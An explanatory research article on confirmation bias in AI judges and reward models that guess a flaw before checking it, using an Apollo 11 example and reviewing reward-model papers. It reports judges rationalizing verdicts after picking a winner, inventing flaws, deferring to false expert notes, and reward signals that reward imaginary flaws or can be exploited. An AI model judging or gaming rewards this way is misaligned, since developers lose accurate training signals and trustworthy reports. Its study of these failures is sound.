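# Confirmation bias in AI evaluators that guess a flaw before checking for it

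## Evaluators that guess a flaw before they look for it

A reward model scores or ranks answers, and developers use its output to train another model. An AI judge is a language model that evaluates an answer or other piece of work, whether or not developers use its verdict for training. A language model that compares two chatbot replies is an AI judge, and it is also a reward model if developers use its comparisons to train another model. "Evaluator" means either of these or a person who assesses work.

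Some evaluators first guess where an answer goes wrong and then look for evidence of that fault. This narrows the search, which helps because a long answer can fail in hundreds of ways and nobody can check them all with equal care. But the evaluator may accept its guess on weak evidence, and it may overlook a fault it never guessed. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people for decades. They call it confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

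### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model changes to earn higher scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the simplest setup. The evaluator takes the prompt x and the finished answer y and returns one number, R(x, y), and training adjusts the model to raise the expected value of that number. Training uses the score in place of the truth, and nothing else in the setup corrects the score if it is wrong.

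A common method, group relative policy optimization, turns scores into training updates by comparing several of the model's answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 become about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable. Subtracting the mean removes harshness that applies equally to every answer, but if the evaluator wrongly faults only some answers, the error remains and distorts the updates.

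NVIDIA uses this chain in its Nemotron models. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) takes a conversation and two candidate replies, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks the pair. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a reward model of the same kind compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and the developers combine the scores into the reward.

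*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that optimization can amplify even slight systematic biases in an evaluator's scoring. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that scored within one percentage point of each other on three standard benchmarks, using each to train the same small model under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one of the two trained models collapsed in quality across general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks. How often an evaluator picks the better answer is evidently too coarse a measure to predict the quality of a model trained with it.

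### Scoring in one pass and writing a critique first

The older kind of reward model outputs only a number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, contrasts these scalar models with generative ones, which also write a critique. Many generative models score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and some write a new rubric for each question. Large commercial systems also use rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 among the models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria.

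A critique gives a reader something to inspect, but the verdict may not rest on it. Developers usually train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning too, and reward it only for naming the answer that human raters preferred. With two answers to choose from, a blind guess earns the reward half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and the share reached 44% for one small model. They counted a critique as sound when it resembled what human raters had written, so a model that noticed a real fault the raters had missed would have lost credit. The share is large even with some allowance for that.

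Training on verdicts alone can also make the critiques worse while the verdicts improve. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both in a model that writes a rubric, compares two answers on each criterion and then picks a winner. Reinforcement learning on the final pick raised the accuracy of that pick from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the accuracy of the judgments on single criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as rationalization, in which the model settles on a winner, perhaps from length or style, and fills in the criteria to match. When they also rewarded the single-criterion judgments, using a separate model that saw one criterion at a time and never the final pick, accuracy rose to 76.2% on the final pick and 63.4% on single criteria.

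### Guess, search, verdict

A hypothesis-first evaluator does more than write a critique before the score. It names suspected flaws, or guesses, before it examines the answer closely, then searches for evidence on each one before giving its verdict. The branch-and-rethink reward model in *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works roughly this way. Its first pass sketches possible problems, and its second rereads the answer to test them.

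Suppose a user asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and when its crew came home. The model answers that Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit, and that all three splashed down in the Pacific on 26 July. The landing date is right, but the crew actually splashed down on 24 July.

Suppose the evaluator is an AI judge with a search tool, and it guesses that the landing date is a day too early. It searches for "Apollo 11" together with "21 July 1969" and finds many pages with that date, because Armstrong stepped onto the surface at 02:56 Universal Time on the 21st, more than six hours after the landing at 20:17 on the 20th. The judge takes these pages as proof and marks the answer down for a wrong landing date, without ever looking up the splashdown.

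Those pages would exist whether the stated landing date was right or wrong, so they are almost no evidence for or against the guess. Their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the guess is true than if it is false, is close to one. A search for the time of the landing itself would have shown whether the date was right.

The well-known method in *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2026) uses "hypothesis" to mean a dimension for scoring texts rather than a guess about a flaw. According to a footnote, the paper uses the term interchangeably with "checklist", "rubric" and "decomposed dimension". A language model draws on 30 texts with human ratings and on summaries of the research literature to propose dimensions that might explain the ratings. The method keeps the five whose scores correlate best with the human ones. For the coherence of a summary, one of these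 is whether the text has a clear introduction, body and conclusion. The judge then scores each new text from 1 to 5 on each of the five dimensions and averages the results.

HypoEval fixes its dimensions before the judge sees a text and applies the same ones to every text. For the Apollo answer, "Are the dates correct?" would be a dimension, whereas "the landing date is a day too early" is a guess. Because a dimension is not a claim about a particular answer, the judge has nothing to confirm. Li and colleagues report good agreement with human raters, but this is therefore not evidence that guessing flaws first is safe. A fault that falls under none of the five dimensions may also go unscored.

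### Two errors that come apart

The judge in the Apollo example makes two errors. The first is over-confirmation, which means accepting guessed flaws as real more often than the evidence warrants. This is a tendency over many cases, so a single false alarm does not prove it. Even a careful evaluator will sometimes accept a false guess because the evidence is misleading. The second error is missing an unanticipated flaw, which is a real flaw the evaluator did not guess. How often an evaluator runs this risk depends on its coverage, the probability that a real flaw is among its guesses.

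A judge can make either error without the other. Suppose a second judge makes the same guess, looks up the time of the landing, finds 20:17 on 20 July and correctly drops its suspicion. With no guess left to test, it passes the answer and misses the wrong splashdown date, 26 July. A third judge over-confirms its guess by accepting the pages about 21 July as proof, but then checks every remaining sentence against an encyclopedia and catches the wrong splashdown date.

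The second and third judges also need different remedies. A stricter standard of proof would help the third judge but not the second. A longer list of guesses might help the second, but it would also add false guesses that the judge could accept by mistake. Probability theory also separates the two problems, using likelihood ratios for how strongly the evidence supports a guess and coverage for whether the list includes the real flaw.

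The verdict may not reveal either error. If the first judge had reported only that the answer contains an error, it would have been right, but for a false reason. Wang and colleagues reproduce a critique that makes both errors. It compares two replies meant to comfort a friend who has lost a job. The reward model criticizes "I'm so sorry to hear" as too sombre, which is a quibble, and misses what the human rater thought was the real problem, that the other reply dismisses the friend's feelings. Nothing indicates that this model guessed a flaw before checking, so the example illustrates the errors but is not evidence of what caused them.

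In training, the reason behind a score can matter more than the score. Suppose another answer in the same group of samples is identical except that it gives 21 July for the landing. The first judge would prefer it, and training would push the model towards the wrong date. Training would do nothing to correct the splashdown date, which is wrong in both answers, because the judge missed that error in both.

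### What confirmation bias is, and three effects that resemble it

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), the standard review, uses the term for selectivity that people are mostly unaware of, unlike a lawyer's deliberate one-sidedness. It separates a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they care about, from an unmotivated form that appears even when they have no stake in the answer. The unmotivated form is the closer model for an AI judge, which has no stake in the date of a Moon landing. Nickerson also reports an argument that much apparent confirmation bias comes from a simpler mistake, which the Apollo judge makes too: people consider how well the evidence fits their hypothesis but not how well it would fit if the hypothesis were false.

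Experiments on AI judges often mix this bias with others, such as anchoring, in which seeing a number shifts a later estimate toward it. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 typically answered 25%, and those who saw 65 typically answered 45%. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested for the same effect in eight language models that graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. They told the models that each text was a revision and had earlier received a low score, which they had in fact drawn at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades than they did without this information, by up to 0.7 points.

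A random score names no flaw, so there is no guess to confirm. The result does not look like pure anchoring either, because in a closer test on a few models, the presence of the note mattered more than the size of the earlier score. The judges may have treated the note as a sign that the text had already failed once, which would make the effect closer to suspicion than to anchoring on a number.

Deference to authority means crediting a claim because of who makes it. *BiasScope* (2026) defines it for AI judges as relying too much on authoritative sources or phrasing while disregarding logic and accuracy. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) presents its experiment as one on confirmation bias. The experiment gave AI judges tools to inspect another system's work, along with a false note that a domain expert had already found the work complete or incomplete, whichever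 contradicted the judge's own earlier verdict. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. In 67% to 75% of the reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words and then sided with the expert, which is mostly deference. Confirmation bias in the strict sense would have changed how the judge gathered or read the evidence. Some of the other reversals do fit this description, because the judge stopped at the first sign in the note's favour or invented support for it.

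The last of the three is preference for one's own output. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models pick story ingredients from a shared list and grade one another's selections on a seven-point scale. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, the preference largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. It returned when the selections were labelled, with the same selections averaging about 4.9 under "your own selection" and 4.5 under "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

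A hypothesis-first evaluator generates its own guesses, so if it clings to one, the cause could be the way it reads evidence or simply the fact that the guess is its own. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to present the same guess both as the evaluator's own and as someone else's. The opposite problem is also possible, since a judge may accept an expert's suspicion out of deference and treat its own with more caution.

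Most experiments on AI judges use suspicions supplied from outside rather than ones the judge forms itself. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews studies of this kind and observes that the experimenters created the misleading signal themselves, for example an injected score, a fabricated assurance or a corrupted tool output. Planted signals are easier to study because experimenters can run the same case with and without the signal and count the harmful flips, which are verdicts that were correct without it and become wrong with it. A judge's own guess changes from run to run, is sometimes right, and cannot be removed without changing the whole procedure. Counting missed flaws is even harder because it requires a complete list of what is wrong with each answer.

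No known study measures both errors in an evaluator that works from its own guesses. Studies of reward models that guess first use the closest procedure, but they mostly report how often the model picks the preferred answer, and that figure can hide either error. Psychologists have studied how people test their own guesses in controlled experiments, and other researchers have recorded what trained examiners miss when they are looking for something specific, but results about people may not hold for language models. Experiments on language models avoid that problem, but the experimenter usually supplies the suspicion.

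## Reward models trained to guess first

Jiao and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the University of Illinois, developed a branch-and-rethink model that uses two turns to compare two responses to the same request. Their tests of versions with parts of the procedure removed are the most direct evidence so far on whether guessing first helps a reward model.

### Two turns and one reward

In the first turn the model reads the request and both responses and chooses up to three criteria that matter most. The paper's main text mentions nine candidate criteria, but the prompt in its appendix lists eight: accuracy, calculation, logic, working code, safety, completeness, adherence to instructions and clarity. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that emphasizes subtle errors, the model chose 2.5 criteria on average. Its choices followed the task, with safety chosen in 91% of the safety cases and working code in 94%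 of the coding cases. Under the chosen criteria it then lists the "critical issues" it sees in each response, or writes that it identified none. These notes are guesses the model makes after reading both responses.

Suppose the model compares two responses to the Apollo 11 question. Response A is the answer with the wrong splashdown date, 26 July. Response B is shorter and gives only the two correct dates. The model would probably choose accuracy as a criterion and might note that A's splashdown date looks late.

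In the second turn, the model rereads the request and the responses along with its own notes. It classifies the task and applies a fixed order of priorities for that type. For factual and technical questions, correctness comes first, then process, then presentation. For creative work, the user's intent comes first, and for tasks with strict constraints, meeting those constraints comes first. The model analyses the responses one at a time, then outputs 1 or 2 to indicate which is better.

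Jiao and colleagues trained both turns by group relative policy optimization, with this reward:

R = R_format + 10 × R_outcome

The format term is 0 if the model keeps to the required layout and −100 if it does not. The outcome term applies only when the layout is right, and it is 0 if the model picks the response labeled as better in the training data and −1 if it picks the other. A comparison can earn 0, −10 or −100. Both turns receive the same reward, which does not depend on whether the guesses were true.

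### The case for narrowing the search

Jiao and colleagues argue that a judge that must consider everything at once examines nothing closely, a problem they call "judgment diffusion". To measure it, they took 100 cases from each of several parts of RM-Bench and had GPT-4o assign every sentence of each critique to a criterion. On coding tasks, only about 25% of the text from RRM-32B, an earlier reward model that reasons in a single pass, addressed whether the code works. Over 75% of the text from Branch-and-rethink addressed either that criterion or precision of calculation.

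The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one criterion against two. It also measures how the text is distributed, not how many errors the model catches, and a model allowed to choose only three criteria will almost inevitably write a concentrated critique. The comparison does show that the older model spreads its attention widely.

The benchmark scores are better evidence. On average across three benchmarks, the version with 14 billion parameters picked the better response 84.2% of the time, and the version with 8 billion 82.6%. The best earlier model with results on all three, RRM-32B, averaged 81.7%, though it is more than twice the size of the larger version. But RRM-32B was also trained differently, so the 2.5-point lead does not isolate the effect of guessing first. The tests with parts removed come closer to isolating it.

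### What the guesses add

| Version | Average, 14B model | Average, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-turn model | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Both turns merged into one | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| Two turns, without criteria or guesses | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| First turn only | 81.7 | 80.0 |

Without the guesses, the second turn only tells the model to evaluate again, and the larger model scores 1.7 points lower. Jiao and colleagues conclude that without guidance, the model spreads its attention too thinly in the second pass, just as it does in a single pass. However, this version also removes the chosen criteria, so some or all of the gain may come from deciding that accuracy matters most, rather than from suspecting that a particular date is wrong. Nobody has tested a version that chooses criteria but names no suspected flaws.

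The first turn alone does worst, losing 2.5 points on average and 3.7 on RMB, a benchmark of everyday scenarios. The researchers' explanation is that without a second look the model "over-emphasizes granular flaws" from its first pass. This is close to what a critic of guessing first would predict, but over-confirmation means accepting a flaw that does not exist, rather than giving too much weight to a real but trivial one. The researchers don't report how often either mistake occurs. The table also shows that a second look alone scores higher than guesses alone at both model sizes.

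Merging the turns lowers the larger model's score by 0.9 points. The model then has to choose criteria, sketch errors and score the responses all at once, and Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to shallower analysis.

They also trained versions that rethink repeatedly, over three or four turns. Accuracy peaked at two turns on all three benchmarks and fell with each added turn. They hypothesize that the model starts to "over-think", inventing subtle errors as it checks repeatedly, or drifts away from the original text. If they are right, repeated fault-finding produces false faults even in a model trained to do it. But the scores may instead have fallen because a longer chain of reasoning with a single reward at the end is harder to train.

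### What the second turn leaves out

Jiao and colleagues present the second turn as a test of the guesses, but the prompt in the appendix only instructs the model to apply the order of priorities to "the quality analysis findings" for each response. It includes no instruction to check whether the noted issues are real or to look for flaws outside the chosen criteria. Calling the issues "findings" also presents suspicions as established facts.

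This does not settle how the trained model behaves. The model can still see both responses, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to look beyond its notes or to drop bad ones. It would help to know how often the second turn withdraws a suspicion and how often it raises a new one, but the paper reports neither count.

Its one worked example is not encouraging. The task is to write a C++ function that returns, in increasing order, the numbers in a list that have no even digit. In the first turn, the model chose three criteria and found no critical issue in either program. In the second, it preferred the first program because the other's demonstration code was commented out. Jiao and colleagues present this as a successful fine distinction between two good answers. They call the programs functionally identical but give no test results, and since the pair comes from a benchmark of subtle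 errors, one program may well have contained a bug. Having found no flaw to follow up, the model used its second turn to judge presentation instead of searching again.

### What preference accuracy hides

All these scores measure how often the model picks the response labelled as better, and a correct pick can hide both errors, as a correct verdict did for the first Apollo judge. For example, the model might prefer B only because it wrongly believes that Michael Collins walked on the Moon and marks A down for placing him in orbit. The benchmark would still count that pick as correct.

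A change in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that guessing first lets a model catch a decisive flaw in five more pairs out of 100 but makes it accept a false, decisive flaw in three others. Accuracy rises by two points, as it would if the model caught two more real flaws and accepted no false ones. So the 1.7-point drop in accuracy when the guesses are removed is compatible with a good deal of over-confirmation or with none.

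### Full reward for an imaginary flaw

Training has the same blind spot, because the reward depends on the same verdict. Jiao and colleagues sample eight attempts at each comparison. Suppose all eight use the proper layout, but six pick the right response and two the wrong one. The rewards are six zeros and two −10s, with a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.3. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an adjusted score of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If three of the right attempts found the late splashdown and three invented a mistake about Collins, training reinforces all six equally. If all eight pick the right response, the adjusted scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from the case, even if some of the reasons were bad.

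A model that invents flaws at random will attribute them to the better response about half the time, and it loses 10 points whenever such a flaw decides the verdict. Training on outcomes therefore discourages inventing flaws that decide the verdict, but not inventing them to justify a winner the model has already picked.

Two of Jiao and colleagues' tests fit this account. When they dropped the format penalty, the model wrote very little and skipped the intended steps. The reward for a right verdict was evidently not enough to make it write guesses. They also tried rewarding the first turn separately, by how much it changed the reward for the final verdict. This nearly doubled the computation and gave a sparse, erratic signal, and the larger model's average fell to 79.9, below every version in the table. They note that the first turn is hard to reward because, unlike the verdict, it has no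 ground truth to compare with.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) identified the same gap in a model that checks mathematical proofs. Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, summarizes the issues it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors, or 0 for a fatal flaw. At first, they set its reward to one minus the difference between its score and an expert's. Inventing a flaw in a correct proof reduces this reward because it lowers the score below 1. But when a proof has a fatal flaw, the verifier can overlook the broken step, object to a sound one, give a score of 0 and still receive the full reward.

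This problem is more likely when a model compares two responses than when it scores one proof at a time. One of the two responses is always worse, so the model can always invent a flaw in the response that should lose.

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. They collected 888 proofs written by language models, and mathematicians marked the errors in each. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that agreed with the mathematicians' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete reason. The average drop across eleven models was 12.3 percentage points. These models read whole proofs without naming suspected flaws first, so the result doesn't measure how much guessing first adds to the gap.

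### Checking whether the flaw exists

Shao and colleagues' remedy was a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the flaws reported by the first one exist. They built it in three steps:

1. They trained an initial verifier on experts' scores of proofs.
2. Experts then scored that verifier's analyses at 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported issues were real and justified the verifier's score.
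3. A second model learned to predict the experts' scores of the analyses.

They then trained the verifier further with a product of three terms:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Previously, a correct score of 0 earned the full reward even if the error cited to justify it was imaginary. Now the reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the analysis, so an analysis that gets a 0 from the meta-verifier earns nothing.

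The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. As the argument about outcome rewards predicts, score accuracy had not revealed the invented issues. The size of the gain is less certain, because the meta-verifier that measured it also supplied the reward. A verifier that had learned to exploit what the meta-verifier misses would show the same improvement.

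Meta-verification addresses over-confirmation but does little to catch flaws the verifier didn't anticipate, since the second model examines the issues the verifier reported. If a proof has two fatal errors and the verifier finds one, its analysis may be correct but incomplete.

To label new proofs without human help, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each one to reduce missed flaws. To remove false alarms, they had the meta-verifier repeatedly check every analysis that reported a problem, and they counted an analysis only if most of those checks confirmed it. A proof received the lowest score any analysis gave it if enough confirmed analyses supported that score, and a score of 1 if no run found a legitimate problem. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed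 that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

The method depends on reported flaws being easier to check than to find. Shao and colleagues say this is true of proofs, but it may not be true of ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues asked language models directly whether a given critique of two chatbot replies was right. On 49 hand-labelled cases, the best model was right 73% of the time and the weakest 27%. When the same models instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human-written critique, they reached 92% and 73%. The sample was small, and these were general models that had not been trained as meta-verifiers. Still, models seem to need either expert training or a reference critique to check critiques reliably.

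### Rewarding the reasons people gave

One way to check a judge's reasons is to compare them with the human reasons that accompany some preference data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one just mentioned, built a test called MetaJudge to do this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split each human explanation into single points, such as "response A exceeds the character limit", and kept cases with three to seven points. The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and another model matches them one to one with the human points. The judge's rationale consistency is the share of human points it recovers.

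Among 19 models, several with similar accuracy differed widely in rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the better response about as often as the larger o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models chose the right response. o3 noted that some of the losing advertisements were too long and that none named the product, and it matched three of the four human points. o3-mini matched none of them. It credited the winner for using emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

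The best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. Their other reasons may still be correct, because the human lists are incomplete too. Rationale consistency mostly penalizes missed flaws. An invented flaw lowers a judge's score only by taking up a place on its list.

Wang, Liu and colleagues got a more worrying result when they trained one model on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 in the first model and rose to 0.37 in the second. Under verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, which the researchers also interpret as rationalization. With reasons in the reward, that share fell to 0.05%. The model trained on both also gave more accurate verdicts, scoring 87.1% on RM-Bench, against 84.9% for verdict-only training, and 82.0% against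 75.7% on JudgeBench, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning.

Their training reward multiplies the correctness of the verdict by a score that depends on which reasons the judge lists and in what order. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge finds two of them. If those two come first, the score is (1/1 + 2/2) ÷ 4 = 0.5. If two reasons that people didn't give come before them, it is (1/3 + 2/4) ÷ 4, or about 0.21. Reasons like these don't change the score if they come last, so the reward discourages a judge from starting with an invented flaw but not from adding one at the end.

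Multiplying the two rewards again mattered. When the researchers added them instead, 16.5% of verdicts contradicted the model's own reasons, compared with 0.9% under multiplication. Rewarding the reasons alone failed in the same way, because the model had no incentive to make its verdict follow from them.

*EnGRICH* (2026) penalizes a judge both for missing human reasons and for making claims that match none of them. The score is 2M / (a + h), where M is the number of matched points, a is the number of claims by the judge and h is the number of human reasons. A judge that matches three of four human reasons and makes no other claims scores 6/7, or 0.86. If it adds seven unmatched claims, it scores 6/14, or 0.43, although it still recovers 75% of the human reasons. The score also penalizes valid objections that no human made.

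Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, use no human reasons and measure unsupported claims and missed issues separately. For unsupported claims, a model checks each statement in a critique against the text it cites and checks whether each conclusion follows. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest statement it relies on. For missed issues, another language model lists the important errors and differences between the two responses without seeing any critique, and the score is the weighted share of that list that the critique addresses. A third score measures whether the verdict follows from the critique's valid points. The researchers take the geometric mean of the three, so a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on another.

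They also found a way to learn from cases where every attempt reaches the right verdict, which provide no training signal under outcome rewards. For each such case, they train the model to prefer the best critique over the worst. With the same source data and the same 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RM-Bench was 76.2%, against 73.5% for training on verdicts alone. The obvious weakness is that a flaw doesn't count as missed if the model that lists the important issues overlooks it, so the method can find a judge's blind spots only where the listing model doesn't share them.

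### One suspicion with an outside check, or eight readings

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design, in which the model that guesses an error does not decide whether the guess is right. A generator writes an answer, a critic names one likely error, and an outside validator checks it. For short biographies, the critic picks a claim it thinks is wrong, and the validator compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0, and if it is right, the rewards are reversed. The generator and critic keep training against each other.

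This prevents the critic from over-confirming its guesses. It can challenge any fact, but a wrong challenge earns it no reward and doesn't lower the generator's. Late in training, about 60% of the facts it challenged were correct, partly because the generator had improved and left fewer errors to find. An evaluator that treated those guesses as findings would have marked mostly true statements as wrong.

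For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The gain depends on the validator's answers. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones in a test on a smaller model, accuracy ended slightly below where it had started. In programming tasks, when the critic stopped learning, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds as the generator adapted to its habits. The share stayed above 39% when the critic kept training.

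A critic that checks only one suspected flaw can miss those it didn't anticipate. The mathematical argument for checking one thing is that an answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. This works if the critic always finds an error when there is one (100% coverage). But if a real critic challenges the Apollo landing date and the validator confirms it, the answer gets full reward even though its splashdown date is wrong. Training partly compensates, because the critic challenges many answers and gets more reward by learning where errors usually are, but this doesn't protect a single verdict on a single answer.

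Kong and colleagues took the opposite approach for proofs. Their verifier reads each proof eight times in separate runs and passes it only if all eight accept it. This addresses missed flaws, since one run may find a gap that the other seven overlooked. On 94 held-out proofs, the share of invalid proofs it caught rose from 77.0% to 85.0%. A single invented flaw is enough to make the verifier reject a valid proof, but the share of valid proofs accepted fell only slightly, from 81.4% to 79.4%.

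Both changes are much smaller than eight independent readings would produce. If the errors were independent and equally likely on every proof, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would pass all eight readings (0.23 to the eighth power), and only 19% of valid proofs would pass (0.814 to the eighth power). In fact, 15% of the invalid proofs passed. The runs evidently share most of their mistakes, as expected when the same model reads the same proof each time. Repeated runs of a hypothesis-first evaluator would probably share mistakes too, because eight runs add little coverage if they keep guessing the same few flaws.

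Earlier training also partly explains why the rule made the verifier reject few valid proofs. Before adding the eight readings, Kong and colleagues had rewarded the verifier for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts, which raised the share of invalid proofs it caught from 67.3% to 72.1%. They had also trained it on about 1,200 repaired, correct proofs, because a verifier that had seen mostly flawed ones rejected too many proofs. Other models would reject more valid proofs under the rule. In the main test, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it mistook something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, for a real error.

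## What probability theory says about testing a guess

Looking where a guess points is often efficient, and probability theory shows when it is and how it can go wrong.

### Which check can refute a guess

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, worked out which checks can prove a guess wrong. They treat a guess as a prediction about every case, including the ones it doesn't name. Suppose a judge reviews a long answer about Apollo 11 and guesses that its errors are the dates. Taken strictly, this implies that every date is wrong and everything else is right. Checking a date is then a positive test, because the guess implies that the date is wrong, and checking a name is a negative test, because the guess implies that the name is right.

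A correct date would refute the guess, and so would a wrong name. Whether the judge can find either depends on how the guess relates to the truth:

| What is really wrong | The guess is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the dates and all the names | Too narrow | No | Yes |
| Only the splashdown date | Too broad | Yes | No |
| Everything about the splashdown, including its date | Partly right | Yes | Yes |
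| Only the names | Entirely wrong | Yes, every time | Yes |
| All the dates and nothing else | Exactly right | No | No |

When the guess is too narrow, the judge can find an error in every date it looks up and grow more confident, but it will never find the errors in the names. The psychologist Peter Wason built a famous experiment around this case, and *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) recreated it for language models. When the guess is too broad, checking names is useless because they are all correct. The judge can detect that it is about to mark correct dates as wrong only by looking up another date, such as the landing date.

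So an evaluator needs positive tests to avoid accepting false guesses, and negative tests to find flaws it didn't guess. In the earlier Apollo example, the second judge ran a good positive test but no negative ones, and the third ran a bad positive test but good negative ones.

People mostly run positive tests, which many psychologists have called confirmation bias, but Klayman and Ha argue that a positive test is often the quicker way to find out that a guess is wrong. Suppose 10 of an answer's 100 claims are wrong, and the guess picks out 10 claims, 6 of which are wrong. A positive test checks one of the 10 guessed claims and refutes the guess 40% of the time. The other four errors are among the remaining 90 claims, so checking one of those refutes the guess only about 4% of the time. In general, if the guess picks out as many cases as are wrong, and the wrong cases are a share p of all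 cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the guess as a check on a case outside it (nine times in this example).

The result depends on the guess being about the right size. If the judge names only one of the ten wrong claims, a positive test can't refute the guess, while checking any other claim has a 9% chance of finding another error. Evaluators that name only a few flaws will often be in this position when an answer is bad. Even when the guess is the right size, only negative tests can find the four errors it misses. Klayman and Ha add that the choice of test should depend on which mistake is worse. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check those it judged competent, but with a dangerous contagious disease it matters more to check people who tested negative.

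### Why a narrow guess is a good place to look

*Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) extended the argument to a tester who must find the one true rule among many candidates but has only a few of them in mind. As in the game of twenty questions, the best check splits the remaining candidates in half. Suppose there are 32 candidates, each true of a random 10% of cases. A case picked at random fits about three of them. A case picked to fit one candidate the tester has in mind fits about four, and a case picked to fit three of those candidates at once fits about six. Six is still well short of 16, which would be an even split, but it is closer than three, so the result will rule out more candidates on average.

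Navarro and Perfors conclude that positive tests are close to the best choice when candidate guesses are typically true of fewer than half of all cases. The advantage shrinks as the tester considers more of the candidates. A tester who considers all of them can choose the case that splits them evenly.

Guesses about flaws usually meet the first condition, since any given flaw is absent from most answers. But in this model exactly one candidate is true, so evidence for one counts against the others, whereas an answer can have several flaws. Confirming that the landing date is wrong gives an evaluator little evidence about the splashdown.

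Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, measure a check by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty over its possible results. Their example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. Suppose that 10% of people eat tripe, that 10% of those who don't eat it feel sick, and that tripe is equally likely to make everyone who eats it sick or to have no effect. Under their formulas, asking a tripe eater how they feel has an expected gain of 0.76 bits, where one bit would remove all uncertainty about the hypothesis. The expected gain from asking whether someone ate tripe is 0.16 bits if the person is sick and 0.05 bits if they are healthy. Asking someone who doesn't eat tripe how they feel has an expected gain of zero.

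The sick person's answer can't refute the hypothesis, since other things also make people sick. Finding a healthy person who had eaten tripe would refute it, but so few healthy people have eaten tripe that asking one would rarely settle the matter. When the things in question are rare, a check that can only support a hypothesis may therefore be more informative than one that could refute it. This assumes that the questioner gives each answer its proper weight, and over-confirmation is a failure to do so.

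### Evidence that would turn up anyway

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, set out the standard rule for weighing evidence, Bayes's theorem in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

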